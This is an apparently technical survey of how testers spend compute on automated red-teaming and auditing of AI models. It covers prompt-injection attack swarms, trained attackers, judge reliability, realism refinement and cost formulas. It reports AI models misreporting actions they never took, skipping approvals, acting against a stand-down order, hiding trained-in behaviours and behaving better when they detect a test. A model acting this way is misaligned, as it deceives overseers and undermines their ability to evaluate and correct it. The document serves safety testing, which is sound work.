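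When the researchers fitted the curve to Qwen2.5 targets only, it also closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which outscored every attacker. But four early Llama models stayed robust even against far stronger attackers, so heavy safety training can outweigh a large gap in capability.

Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether to spend money on the judge that gives the attacker feedback during the search. They ran one attack method with two fixed attackers and varied the judge's strength. The success rate within 25 attempts barely changed. A stronger judge only made it more likely that the attempt it ranked highest was a success.

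This result depends on a separate, reliable classifier that checked all 25 replies afterwards, so a tester still needs a reliable judge for the final verdict. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind simpleaudit, compares final judges with GPT-5. Of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity, a judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44 per cent as low or harmless. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters made this mistake about 10 per cent of the time.

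### Frontier attackers in 2026

The attackers in that study were open models from 2025 or earlier. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) measures how much frontier attackers add. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The team built 100 simulated office and household scenarios, and counted an attack as successful if the agent made a particular harmless tool call unrelated to its task. Sixteen copies of the attacker model worked on each scenario and shared notes. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios they attacked successfully within 150 queries to the target.

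| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The cheapest attacker is good enough for the first two targets. Against the next two, Argon's success rate is more than double that of any Flash model. None of the three Flash attackers succeeded against Argon itself.

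By the 3/n rule, their true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. In another set of runs against Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a success rate of 0.9 per cent, and two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, reached about 3 per cent. At 0.9 per cent per 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash would need at least 2,300 queries per scenario to match Argon's 13 per cent. That estimate is very rough because it is based on about one broken scenario.

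Extra attempts also helped the strong attacker more than its first 150 suggest. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the limit to 320 queries, Argon's attacks on itself succeeded in 34 of the scenarios, up from 13.

The capability gap alone does not predict these results. When each Gemini model attacked itself, the gap was always zero, yet the success rates were 83, 18, 27 and 13 per cent. In the sigmoid fit, b differs greatly between models, presumably because Google trained the later ones harder against this kind of attack. A tester therefore needs to run a small pilot on the actual target before using exam scores to choose an auditor.

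It is also unclear which scores best predict attack success. Panfilov and colleagues found that success followed an attacker's results in social-science subjects more closely than those in science and mathematics. Among the five attackers Kurakin and colleagues compared, success broadly followed scores on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cybersecurity skill. Argon scored 87 per cent on that test, and the next best model scored 54.

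The table does not show the dollar cost of Argon's advantage because Kurakin and colleagues counted only queries. They also ran the Gemini models without their normal safety classifiers, which outside testers usually cannot turn off.

### When the strong model refuses

Researchers who use strong attackers usually make sure they won't refuse. Panfilov and colleagues retrained theirs, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) includes an experiment with an internal model trained to be helpful without safety limits. That model's success rose as it made more queries. A tester who pays for calls to a commercial model also has to deal with its refusals and any filters the provider runs.

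These filters can block even work that involves no attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 only to classify attack texts that other models had already written. The provider's safety filter blocked 384 of 7,455 calls, about 5 per cent. The blocked calls removed about 10 per cent of one attack method's successes and 5 per cent of another's from the study's analysis of variety.

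The cost of refusals depends on whether they are random or always fall on the same behaviours. Suppose the strong model from the earlier example, which costs 1 dollar per attempt with p = 0.10, refuses half of its attempts at random, at 10 cents per refusal. The average attempt then costs 55 cents and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so finding a failure costs 11 dollars instead of 10. But if the model always refuses to work on half of the behaviours, the tester needs another auditor for that half, even if that auditor is weaker.

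Testers can easily mistake a refusal for a safe target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) covers 400 runs in which several models tried to break into the same vulnerable system. The researchers judged Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, the most reliable choice for confirming known weaknesses. It fully succeeded in 85 per cent of its runs and never refused, though it missed one type of weakness every time. The researchers' first draft had mixed up refusals, failures of ability and provider errors such as overloaded servers, so they reclassified the runs and now recommend logging the three separately.

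### Can an auditor be too strong?

Gautam and colleagues argue that an auditor can be too capable when the aim is to compare models. Their tool, simpleaudit, scores each target from 0 to 100 based on how severely it fails on a fixed set of scenarios. A very strong auditor makes every candidate fail, so they all get similarly low scores and the buyer cannot tell which is safer. On its *SimpleAudit* page, Simula therefore advises users to match the auditor to the range of the targets rather than pick the strongest model by default.

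The evidence is thin. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen model, each in its normal form and with its refusals removed, on eight Norwegian scenarios, and ran every combination ten times. The normal models scored lower with stronger auditors, and their scores fell within a narrow band when GPT-5 was the auditor.

They also used AUROC to measure how well the scores separate normal models from altered ones. AUROC is the chance that a random run of the normal model scores higher than a random run of the altered one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table compares a 35-billion-parameter auditor with a 122-billion-parameter one.

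| Target's parameters | 35B judge: 35B auditor → 122B auditor | 122B judge: 35B auditor → 122B auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.970 → 0.890 | 0.955 → 1.000 |
| 9 billion | 0.995 → 0.905 | 1.000 → 0.980 |
| 35 billion | 1.000 → 0.995 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

With the smaller judge, the stronger auditor separated the models less well at every size. With the larger judge, the results stayed close to perfect and showed no trend. Each comparison has only ten runs on each side, and the two auditors' confidence intervals overlap even in the worst case. The main support for the claim is therefore the GPT-5 result on eight scenarios.

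The Google DeepMind results show the same effect on a larger set of scenarios. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are 8 points apart when Gemini 3.6 Flash is the attacker, but only 2 points apart when Argon is. Among better-defended targets, the stronger attacker widens the gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon are 53 points apart with Argon as attacker, compared with 24 points with the weakest attacker. An auditor is therefore most useful for ranking targets that it breaks some of the time, which supports Simula's advice to match the auditor to the target.

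A weak auditor does not necessarily give a more accurate picture. Three models that a strong attacker breaks equally often may well be equally unsafe against a determined opponent. A tester can also find differences between them with the same auditor by recording how many attempts each model withstands before it fails, much as Davies did with the time needed to break a model.

Gautam and colleagues limit their claim to comparison and accept that a stronger auditor is better at finding failures. For ranking, the matched auditor is also cheaper. Replacing their 122-billion-parameter auditor and judge with GPT-5 multiplied token use by about 1.8, not counting any difference in price per token.

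### Finding evidence and recognising it

In an open-ended audit, the auditor has to provoke the unwanted behaviour and work out what it has seen. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a benchmark that tests both steps. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. They used two methods to teach the behaviour and two to teach concealment, which gave four versions for each behaviour.

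The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 set-ups. The success rate averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

The best tools overall used a second, cheap model to write a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts and return all the replies. On the easiest version of the model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, an auditor that could only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. The count rose to 8 with a tool that lists concepts active inside the model, and to 15 with either of two batch tools.

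But many tools that produced good evidence did not help the auditor, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons:

- **The auditor did not use the tool.** In two-thirds of the audits that offered one prompting tool, the auditor never called it. It found the relevant behaviours in only about 15 per cent of audits, although the batch version of the same tool found them reliably.
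- **The tool distracted it.** Auditors that read summaries of earlier Petri conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them. On the easiest models, they did 5 points worse than auditors with no tool. A tool that pushed the target towards honesty cost 11 points, because the target then confessed to faults it did not have.
- **The auditor misread the evidence.** Petri's summaries of one model described its rising enthusiasm over a conversation directly, but auditors took this for sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

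On the hardest models, the auditor did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 points.

The chance that an audit succeeds is the chance that evidence turns up, multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises it. Cheap models can make evidence more likely to turn up by trying many prompts, as the batch tools did. A stronger auditor might do more to improve recognition, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because Sheshadri and colleagues tested only Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The scoring rule also somewhat overstates how well every set-up performs, since in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten guesses.

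### A small attacker trained for the job

A tester can also spend the money on training a small model to attack. Damianakis and Psounis compared this with using a general model with no attack training, and they counted the cost of training. The trained attacker, Climbing the Hill (CtH), has 4 billion parameters and was trained by trial and error against increasingly robust targets. Damianakis and Psounis's own method, AutoPI, has a general model with 35 billion parameters write many short attempts and rework the ones that fail. A third method, PIMiner, first builds a library of strategies and then writes about 10,000 tokens per attempt.

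Each method could use as much computing as one full AutoPI run on 949 prompt-injection scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The researchers then ran the methods against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 scenarios, this time with as many attempts as their budget allowed.

| Method | Training (GPU-hours) | GPU-seconds per attempt, training included | Attempts allowed per scenario | Success against Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken against Haiku 5.5 |
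|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | at least 78 | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% | 5 of 97 |
| AutoPI (highest-success setting) | none | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% | 6 of 97 |
| PIMiner | about 2 | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% | 5 of 97 |
| One fixed text | none | – | 1 | 10.4% | 4 of 97 |

Against Qwen, the small trained model beat AutoPI with about a fifteenth as many attempts. It broke 42.6 per cent of scenarios on its first try, so training had raised its p a lot. Against Haiku 5.5, the advantage disappeared. No method broke more than two scenarios beyond the four that the fixed text had already broken, and the differences are too small to rank the methods.

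The result also depends on how the researchers spread the training compute. The 4.7 GPU-seconds figure spreads CtH's 78 GPU-hours over all of its roughly 99,000 attempts in the study. By the same accounting, the full AutoPI run on the 949 scenarios used only about 51 GPU-hours, so a tester who trained CtH for that one job would exceed the budget on training alone. Training makes sense for a team that will reuse the attacker many times. The 78 hours are also a low estimate, because CtH's developers trained the released version against paid frontier models and did not report the cost.

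Reusing a trained attacker has limits because targets change. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained to break one model often do poorly against newer ones, and *AutoPI* suggests that a more robust target might require a further stage of training.

A middle course is to give an untrained model a library of attacks that worked before. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. A ready-made library raised the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker from 9 to 27 per cent, but Argon's only from 65 to 66. When each attacker started with an empty library and added its successes as it went, Argon reached 95 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 39.

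Training an attacker for success can also narrow the range of attacks it finds. Damianakis and Psounis sorted the successful attacks on Qwen into 34 known types. CtH's successful attacks covered 21 types, but nearly all of the attacks relied on the same one. AutoPI's broader setting covered 31 types but broke only 42.9 per cent of scenarios, about half of CtH's rate. CtH would be the better choice for testing whether a target can be broken, while the broader search would be more useful for finding varied examples to retrain the target.

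## What longer reasoning and refinement buy

With a given auditor, "longer reasoning" can mean any of three ways to put more work into each attempt. The auditor can write more thinking tokens before each message, which adds output tokens at every turn. It can take more turns with the target, which lengthens the history it has to reread. Or it can draft a message several times and send only the best draft, which multiplies the auditor's calls but adds none to the target's.

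Several teams have measured what extra turns and extra drafts do for safety tests. Few have tested extra thinking on its own.

### Building each attempt on the last

In best-of-N sampling, the auditor makes each attempt without using the results of earlier ones, whereas in *sequential refinement* it sees the result of each attempt before making the next. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* compares the two, with an internal model without safety limits as the attacker and a GPT-5-series model as the target. In each test case, the target had a high-priority instruction, and the attacker could fill one slot in the conversation with a message meant to make the target break it.

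Under best-of-N, the attacker made N separate tries. Under refinement, it sent a draft to the target, read the reply and feedback from judge models, and revised the draft, all within one context. With the same number of target queries, the refining attacker broke a larger share of the test cases, and its lead grew with more queries.

A growing lead makes sense if refinement raises p on the hard cases that remain after many attempts. An attacker that has seen fifty failures on such a case can drop what did not work, so its next attempt may be more likely to succeed than its first.

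The attacker's skill still limits what refinement can achieve. OpenAI also gave ten data-theft scenarios to GPT-5.5 and to GPT-Red, an attacker it made by training GPT-5.5 further, and plotted their successes against the tokens they used. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. The test is small, with ten scenarios and three runs per attacker, but it suggests that at some point, giving the same attacker more tokens can produce almost no further successes.

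### Equal queries are not equal dollars

OpenAI's comparison counts queries to the target, but an attacker that keeps its past results in context also pays more for each query because it has to reread them. If each attempt adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the attacker reads 9.9 million tokens of its own history over 100 attempts. An independent attacker that reads a 2,000-token brief each time reads 200,000. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the refining attacker's reading costs the same as about 1.2 million tokens at full price, which is still about six times what the independent attacker pays without any discount. The refining attacker also has to wait for each result, while independent attempts can run at the same time.

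How much this matters depends on which model uses most of the tokens. In *AMT-X* (2026), a red-teaming method that works over several messages, the target does. One test run cost 6.7 cents per attack, and the attacker, Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for only 31 per cent of the total. Conversations were short, with a median of two turns among the successful ones, so there was little history to reread. In Petri audits, the auditor usually uses the most tokens.

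Two attackers that refine their attacks under the same query limit can still use different amounts of computation. *SIR* (2026) compares its own attacker with the earlier MUZZLE on agents that operate a computer. Each could run the target up to ten times per task and adapt after every run. SIR reached its first success in about half as many runs as MUZZLE. MUZZLE also made a series of extra model calls before every run, so the difference in total computation was larger than the difference in runs.

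Another mistake is to credit the conversation with gains that come from having more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86 per cent success with five turns and 35 per cent with one, and attributes the improvement to the attacker's use of the target's earlier replies. But five independent messages with a 35 per cent chance each would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower because the chance of success differs between requests, so the conversation may have helped, but we can't tell by how much from the two published numbers. Zhang and colleagues raise the same doubt about multi-turn attacks in general.

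### Rewriting a message before the target sees it

In an audit, longer reasoning and refinement can make the test more convincing. Capable targets often detect that the users and documents in a Petri audit are invented, and may then behave better than they would in real use, a problem researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Petri's developers first dealt with this by adding a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and triggers a rewrite if the message looks implausible. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that on Claude models the classifier cut evaluation awareness by a median of 37 per cent, and by 47 per cent when combined with hand-edited scenarios. The rewrite happens only when the classifier flags a message, so a tester cannot increase realism by spending more.

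*Critique refinement* removes that limit. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe a procedure that runs at every turn of the audit:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user message or a simulated tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation, the draft and the auditor's instructions, and advises on how to make the draft look more like real use.
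3. The auditor writes a new draft with this advice.
4. Another copy of the target compares the old and new drafts and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner is the draft to beat in the next round.
5. After the last round, the auditor sends the winning draft to the target and drops the losing drafts and the advice from its context.

The number of rounds is the *depth*. A tester can also run several of these chains at once, each from its own first draft, and compare the winners in a knockout. The number of chains is the *breadth*. With depth I and breadth N, each turn needs N(1 + I) drafts, N × I pieces of advice and N(1 + I) − 1 comparisons. The main experiment used depth 2 and breadth 4, so each turn needed 12 drafts, 8 pieces of advice, 11 comparisons and 1 call to the target. An ordinary Petri turn needs two calls. Because losing drafts do not stay in the context, compute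 grows in proportion to the number of drafts, not its square.

Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of the target one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the copy ranked the audit as more realistic, so 50 per cent means it could not tell the two apart. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each audit ran for at most 30 turns on one of 149 Petri scenarios. The costs in the table are averages over 50 of those scenarios and leave out the judge.

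| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary audit | Realism win rate, refined audit | Cost of ordinary audit | Cost of refined audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

Refinement multiplied the cost of an audit by 18 to 29. The models still picked out the real transcript in 74 to 94 per cent of pairs, but they voiced less suspicion during the audits that they were being tested.

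The costs for refined audits are estimates that assume working prompt caching. The researchers actually paid $38.10 per audit on Sonnet 4.6, about twice the estimate, and $79.30 on Opus 4.8. Their program marked text for caching that changed with every comparison, so they paid Anthropic's 25 per cent surcharge for storing text on nearly every comparison and almost never earned the discount for reusing it. The average bill across all 149 Sonnet audits was $34.17. Comparisons accounted for $13.38, although each produced only a few tokens of output, while the advice cost $9.62, the drafts $9.09 and the target $2.09. A tester who copies the method should check the cache statistics before cutting the search.

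### Depth, breadth and drifting off task

Ahlqvist and colleagues varied depth and breadth separately on Sonnet 4.6, using 50 scenarios. With one chain, raising depth from zero to 16 rounds of advice lifted the realism win rate from 9 to 34 per cent. Raising only breadth, to as many as eight drafts without advice, barely improved it. Their explanation is that each round of advice points to a particular flaw, which the next draft can remove. Extra drafts without advice are more samples from the same auditor, so they show the same tendencies.

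Besides costing more money, depth made audits keep less closely to their instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for this fell from 0.89 to 0.79 at 16 rounds, while breadth alone left it unchanged. Much of what makes a scenario look like a test is the temptation the auditor has to put in front of the target, and advice on realism tends to remove that temptation.

The drift was worst when GPT-5.5 was the target, where the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 at the main setting. GPT-5.5 also wrote the advice in those audits. On ten drift-prone scenarios, the score recovered when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as adviser, but not when it replaced GPT-5.5 in either of its other roles. Only about 9 per cent of GPT-5.5's advice mentioned the scenario's particular aim, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's. The realism gains also appeared on scenarios where the audit stayed close to its instructions,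 so drift does not explain them.

The refined audits also found different failures. Petri's judge gives each transcript an overall score for concerning behaviour, and refinement raised this score for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it for GPT-5.5. The refined audits were less blunt and built up more slowly. Ordinary audits of Sonnet 4.6 tended to make the harmful purpose explicit, and the model refused. It more often complied when the same harm was part of routine work, and the number of transcripts with a marked failure of this kind rose from 4 to 19. In Opus 4.8, transcripts with marked misreporting or skipped approvals rose from 5 to 14. The longer refined audits gave it more chances to report actions it had not taken.

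GPT-5.5's failures in ordinary audits often came from drastic steps under pressure. In one power-station scenario, it sent out an alert after a director had ordered it to stand down. In the refined version, nobody gave such an order and a manager was within reach, and GPT-5.5 kept the matter inside the company. Its lower score in the refined audit could mean that the ordinary audit exaggerated the risk, or that the refined one no longer tested for it. But the score also fell on the scenarios where the audit followed its instructions closely, which suggests that the ordinary audit exaggerated the risk.

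### The same money on more turns

Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent a similar sum on a longer search. They raised the limit from 30 turns to 235, let the auditor roll the conversation back and try other branches, and stopped it from finishing early. The typical audit had eight branches on Sonnet 4.6, nine on Opus 4.8 and five on GPT-5.5. These audits cost $24.90, $43.90 and $30.40 on the three targets, or 1.1 to 1.3 times the estimated cost of refinement with working caches.

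The table compares realism win rates on 50 scenarios. For the long audits, it shows the most realistic branch.

| Target | Ordinary audit | Best branch of a 235-turn audit | Refined audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Extra branches improved realism somewhat on Sonnet 4.6 and negligibly on the other two models. The researchers chose the best branch using one half of the real transcripts and scored it against the other half. Using the same transcripts for both steps raised Sonnet's figure from 17.6 to 25.8 per cent, because the highest of eight noisy scores is partly due to luck.

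The longer search was better at finding bad behaviour. On all three targets, the most concerning branch of the long audit scored higher than the refined audit. Picking the top score from several branches inflates this result too, since the judge's errors affect which branch scores highest. Later branches also followed instructions less closely, with average scores falling from 0.85 to 0.88 on the first branch to about 0.5 from the fourth onwards. When the researchers allowed only branches that stayed near the first one on this measure, the long audit's advantage on Sonnet 4.6 nearly vanished. Its best branch scored 0.36 for concerning behaviour, compared with 0.35 for the refined audit and 0.23 for an ordinary audit.

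Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more turns for a tester who wants to elicit as much misbehaviour as possible from current models, and refinement for one who worries that the target is behaving well because it has spotted the test. Their control does not include spending the same money on separate audits. Twenty dollars would buy about 20 ordinary audits of Sonnet 4.6, each starting afresh from its instructions, and these might drift less than the late branches of a single long audit.

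Some gains in realism take little inference. A second method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, so that it sees a genuine system prompt and tool definitions. On 24 coding scenarios, this raised the realism win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The gains on the other three targets were too small to be statistically reliable. Adding four rounds of refinement brought GPT-5.5 to 9 per cent. When the auditor tried to re-create 50 real coding sessions, however, DISH and refinement together did not consistently beat the better of the two alone.

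### How long to let a run continue

Testers have to divide a budget of turns between runs, and the best division depends on the task. The clearest measurements come from capability tests, in which the target model itself acts as the agent and the tester wants to know whether it could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests before and after models are released.

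*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and their context was compacted when it grew too long. The researchers then asked how the models would have done if the same tokens had been split across ten runs, each a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

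| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten short runs | Total at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
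| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Ten short runs do much better than one long run on the last two benchmarks, where the model answers a question without tools. On the others, the model has to build up a solution over many steps, and a run cut to a tenth of its length often ends before it makes much progress. The advantage of ten runs also shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved fewer problems in ten short runs than in one long run, though the test had only 12 problems.

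If audits follow the same pattern, a tester can split a budget across many small attempts when each attempt is one message and one reply. An audit that needs 20 turns to set up a believable situation is closer to the software tasks, and ten audits of three turns each would probably find little. No one seems to have tested this directly with auditors.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether models use extra submissions better when they are told which answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically reliable difference. These results fit OpenAI's result with refining attackers, which also received feedback on each try, and suggest that the benefit of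 feedback will vary between tests.

When testing for dangerous capabilities, the main risk is stopping too early. In an earlier article, AISI observed that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* now reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

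AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, this is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looks about 60 per cent faster at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A failed run at 2.5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

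More tokens are not always worth the cost. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25 per cent. But evaluators already allow up to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and raising those limits to 10 and 30 million added only 1.3 and 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points. According to AISI, extra compute helps most where the agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

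### Direct tests of reasoning effort

None of these experiments varied how long the auditor reasoned before each move. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave theirs an allowance of 10,000 thinking tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues set the limit at 16,000 per call. Few studies directly test reasoning effort in attackers and auditors, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of agents and from judges. The security company Snyk has also compared reasoning effort settings for finding software bugs.

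For agents in general, more effort does not reliably improve results. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) covers eight models on four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On simple tasks that a model solved at every level, higher effort only added cost. Agents with higher effort sometimes took a different approach, often with more checking of their own work, some of it redundant. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money.

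An auditor's cost per failure found is c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is the probability that it finds a failure. If reasoning makes up half of c, four times as much reasoning raises c 2.5 times. The extra reasoning then lowers the cost per failure only if it raises p more than 2.5 times. Over a 30-turn audit, going from 1,000 to 5,000 thinking tokens per turn adds 120,000 output tokens. The same increase adds only 4,000 for a judge that reads the transcript once, so a tester loses little by getting the judge's effort setting wrong.

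In tests of judges, the benefit of longer reasoning depended heavily on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on grading 200 proofs at its default setting and at high effort. High effort raised reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84 per cent. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, going from minimal to very high effort raised agreement from 72 to 84 per cent.

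More effort can also make a judge worse. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests models as judges of agents that operate a computer. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to human annotators at deciding whether an agent had completed each part of a task. It did much worse at deciding whether that part was feasible, scoring 61.9 against 91.6 for humans. On this question, Sol and a related model, Terra, generally scored lower as their reasoning effort rose. Some models also did better with no reasoning than with a little. On tight budgets, though, a smaller model at higher effort often beat a larger one at lower effort and cost less.

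The value of reasoning also depends on the kind of verdict a judge gives. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines judges that look for missing facts in AI-written clinical notes. A two-stage checking procedure improved on a single judge, and a rerun without reasoning showed that the gain did not come from reasoning effort. A small pilot then let the checker also mark facts as partly present. Without reasoning, it marked 147 facts as present, 3 as absent and none as partial. With medium reasoning effort, it began to use the partial label. Similarly, a safety judge may need reasoning to grade severity, even if a judge that only answers yes or no does not.

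A weak judge does more damage when another model is optimising against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained on scores from judges with different levels of reasoning. Models trained with a low-effort judge reached high scores sooner, but more of the gain came from exploiting the judge's mistakes. A medium-effort judge produced better models, and a high-effort judge produced the best models on average.

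An auditor that revises its message after every score is also searching for whatever the judge scores highly, though over dozens of attempts rather than a whole training run, so some of its apparent successes will be replies that fool the judge. Panfilov and colleagues found little benefit from a stronger judge during the search, so a tester who can afford only one careful judge should save it for the final check.

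## Checking and combining what the runs produce

The formula c/p leaves out the work of the final check. Someone has to read the outputs the judge flags and discard the *false flags*, which are outputs wrongly marked as failures. Extra runs are worthwhile only if that person can keep up.

### Adding the cost of checking

Let f be the chance that an attempt produces a false flag, and v the cost of checking one flagged output. An attempt costs c to run and produces a flag of some kind with probability p + f, so it adds v(p + f) in checking on average. A real failure turns up once in 1/p attempts, which makes the cost per confirmed failure

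[c + v(p + f)]/p

The table applies this to the two invented models from earlier. The assumptions are that a check costs 1 dollar (one minute of a reviewer's time at 60 dollars an hour) and that the cheap model's attempts produce many more false flags.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt, c (dollars) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Chance of a real failure, p | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of a false flag, f | 20% | 2% |
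| Cost per failure if checking is free (dollars) | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Flagged outputs to check per real failure | 11 | 1.2 |
| Cost per confirmed failure (dollars) | 13.50 | 11.20 |

The cost per confirmed failure is c/p + v(1 + f/p), where c is the cost of a run, p is the chance that it produces a real failure, f is the chance that it produces a false alarm, and v is the cost of checking one output. The term in brackets is the number of outputs someone has to check for each real failure. The cheap model costs less per confirmed failure only when a check costs under about 77 cents. Few people can judge a 30-turn transcript in under a minute, so a check will probably cost more than that. At 10 dollars a check, the cheap model costs 112.50 dollars per confirmed failure and the strong model costs 22 dollars.

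The reversal depends on the cheap model's high false-flag rate, f. If its f were only 2 per cent, like the strong model's, it would cost 4.50 dollars per confirmed failure, far less than the strong model. A tester therefore has to measure f for each pairing of auditor and judge, especially with small models, whose false alarms are a known problem in searches for software bugs.

False flags also matter more as a search goes on. In the earlier worked example of repeated sampling, the chance of success per attempt fell from 3.4 to 0.36 per cent after 100 unsuccessful attempts. If f stays at 1 per cent, the number of checks per real failure rises from 1.3 to 3.8.

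A tester can reduce costs by having a second, more careful judge read the flagged outputs before a person does. Suppose this judge costs 5 cents per output, keeps 90 per cent of the real failures and lets through 20 per cent of the false flags. The cheap model's cost per confirmed failure falls from 13.50 dollars to about 6.60. The strong model's rises from 11.20 to about 12.20, because the second judge discards a tenth of its real failures and has few false flags to remove. The cheap model benefits less if the two judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge lets through 60 per cent of the false flags, for example, the cheap model's cost per confirmed failure is about 11 dollars.

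### How often judges are right

Real judges trade missed cases against false alarms. Hall and Thompson (2026) measured this trade-off in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using a set of agent transcripts called MALT. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, built MALT from models' attempts at its own test tasks, and its reviewers labelled part of it by hand for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson asked five models, including GPT-5, the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the same cases.

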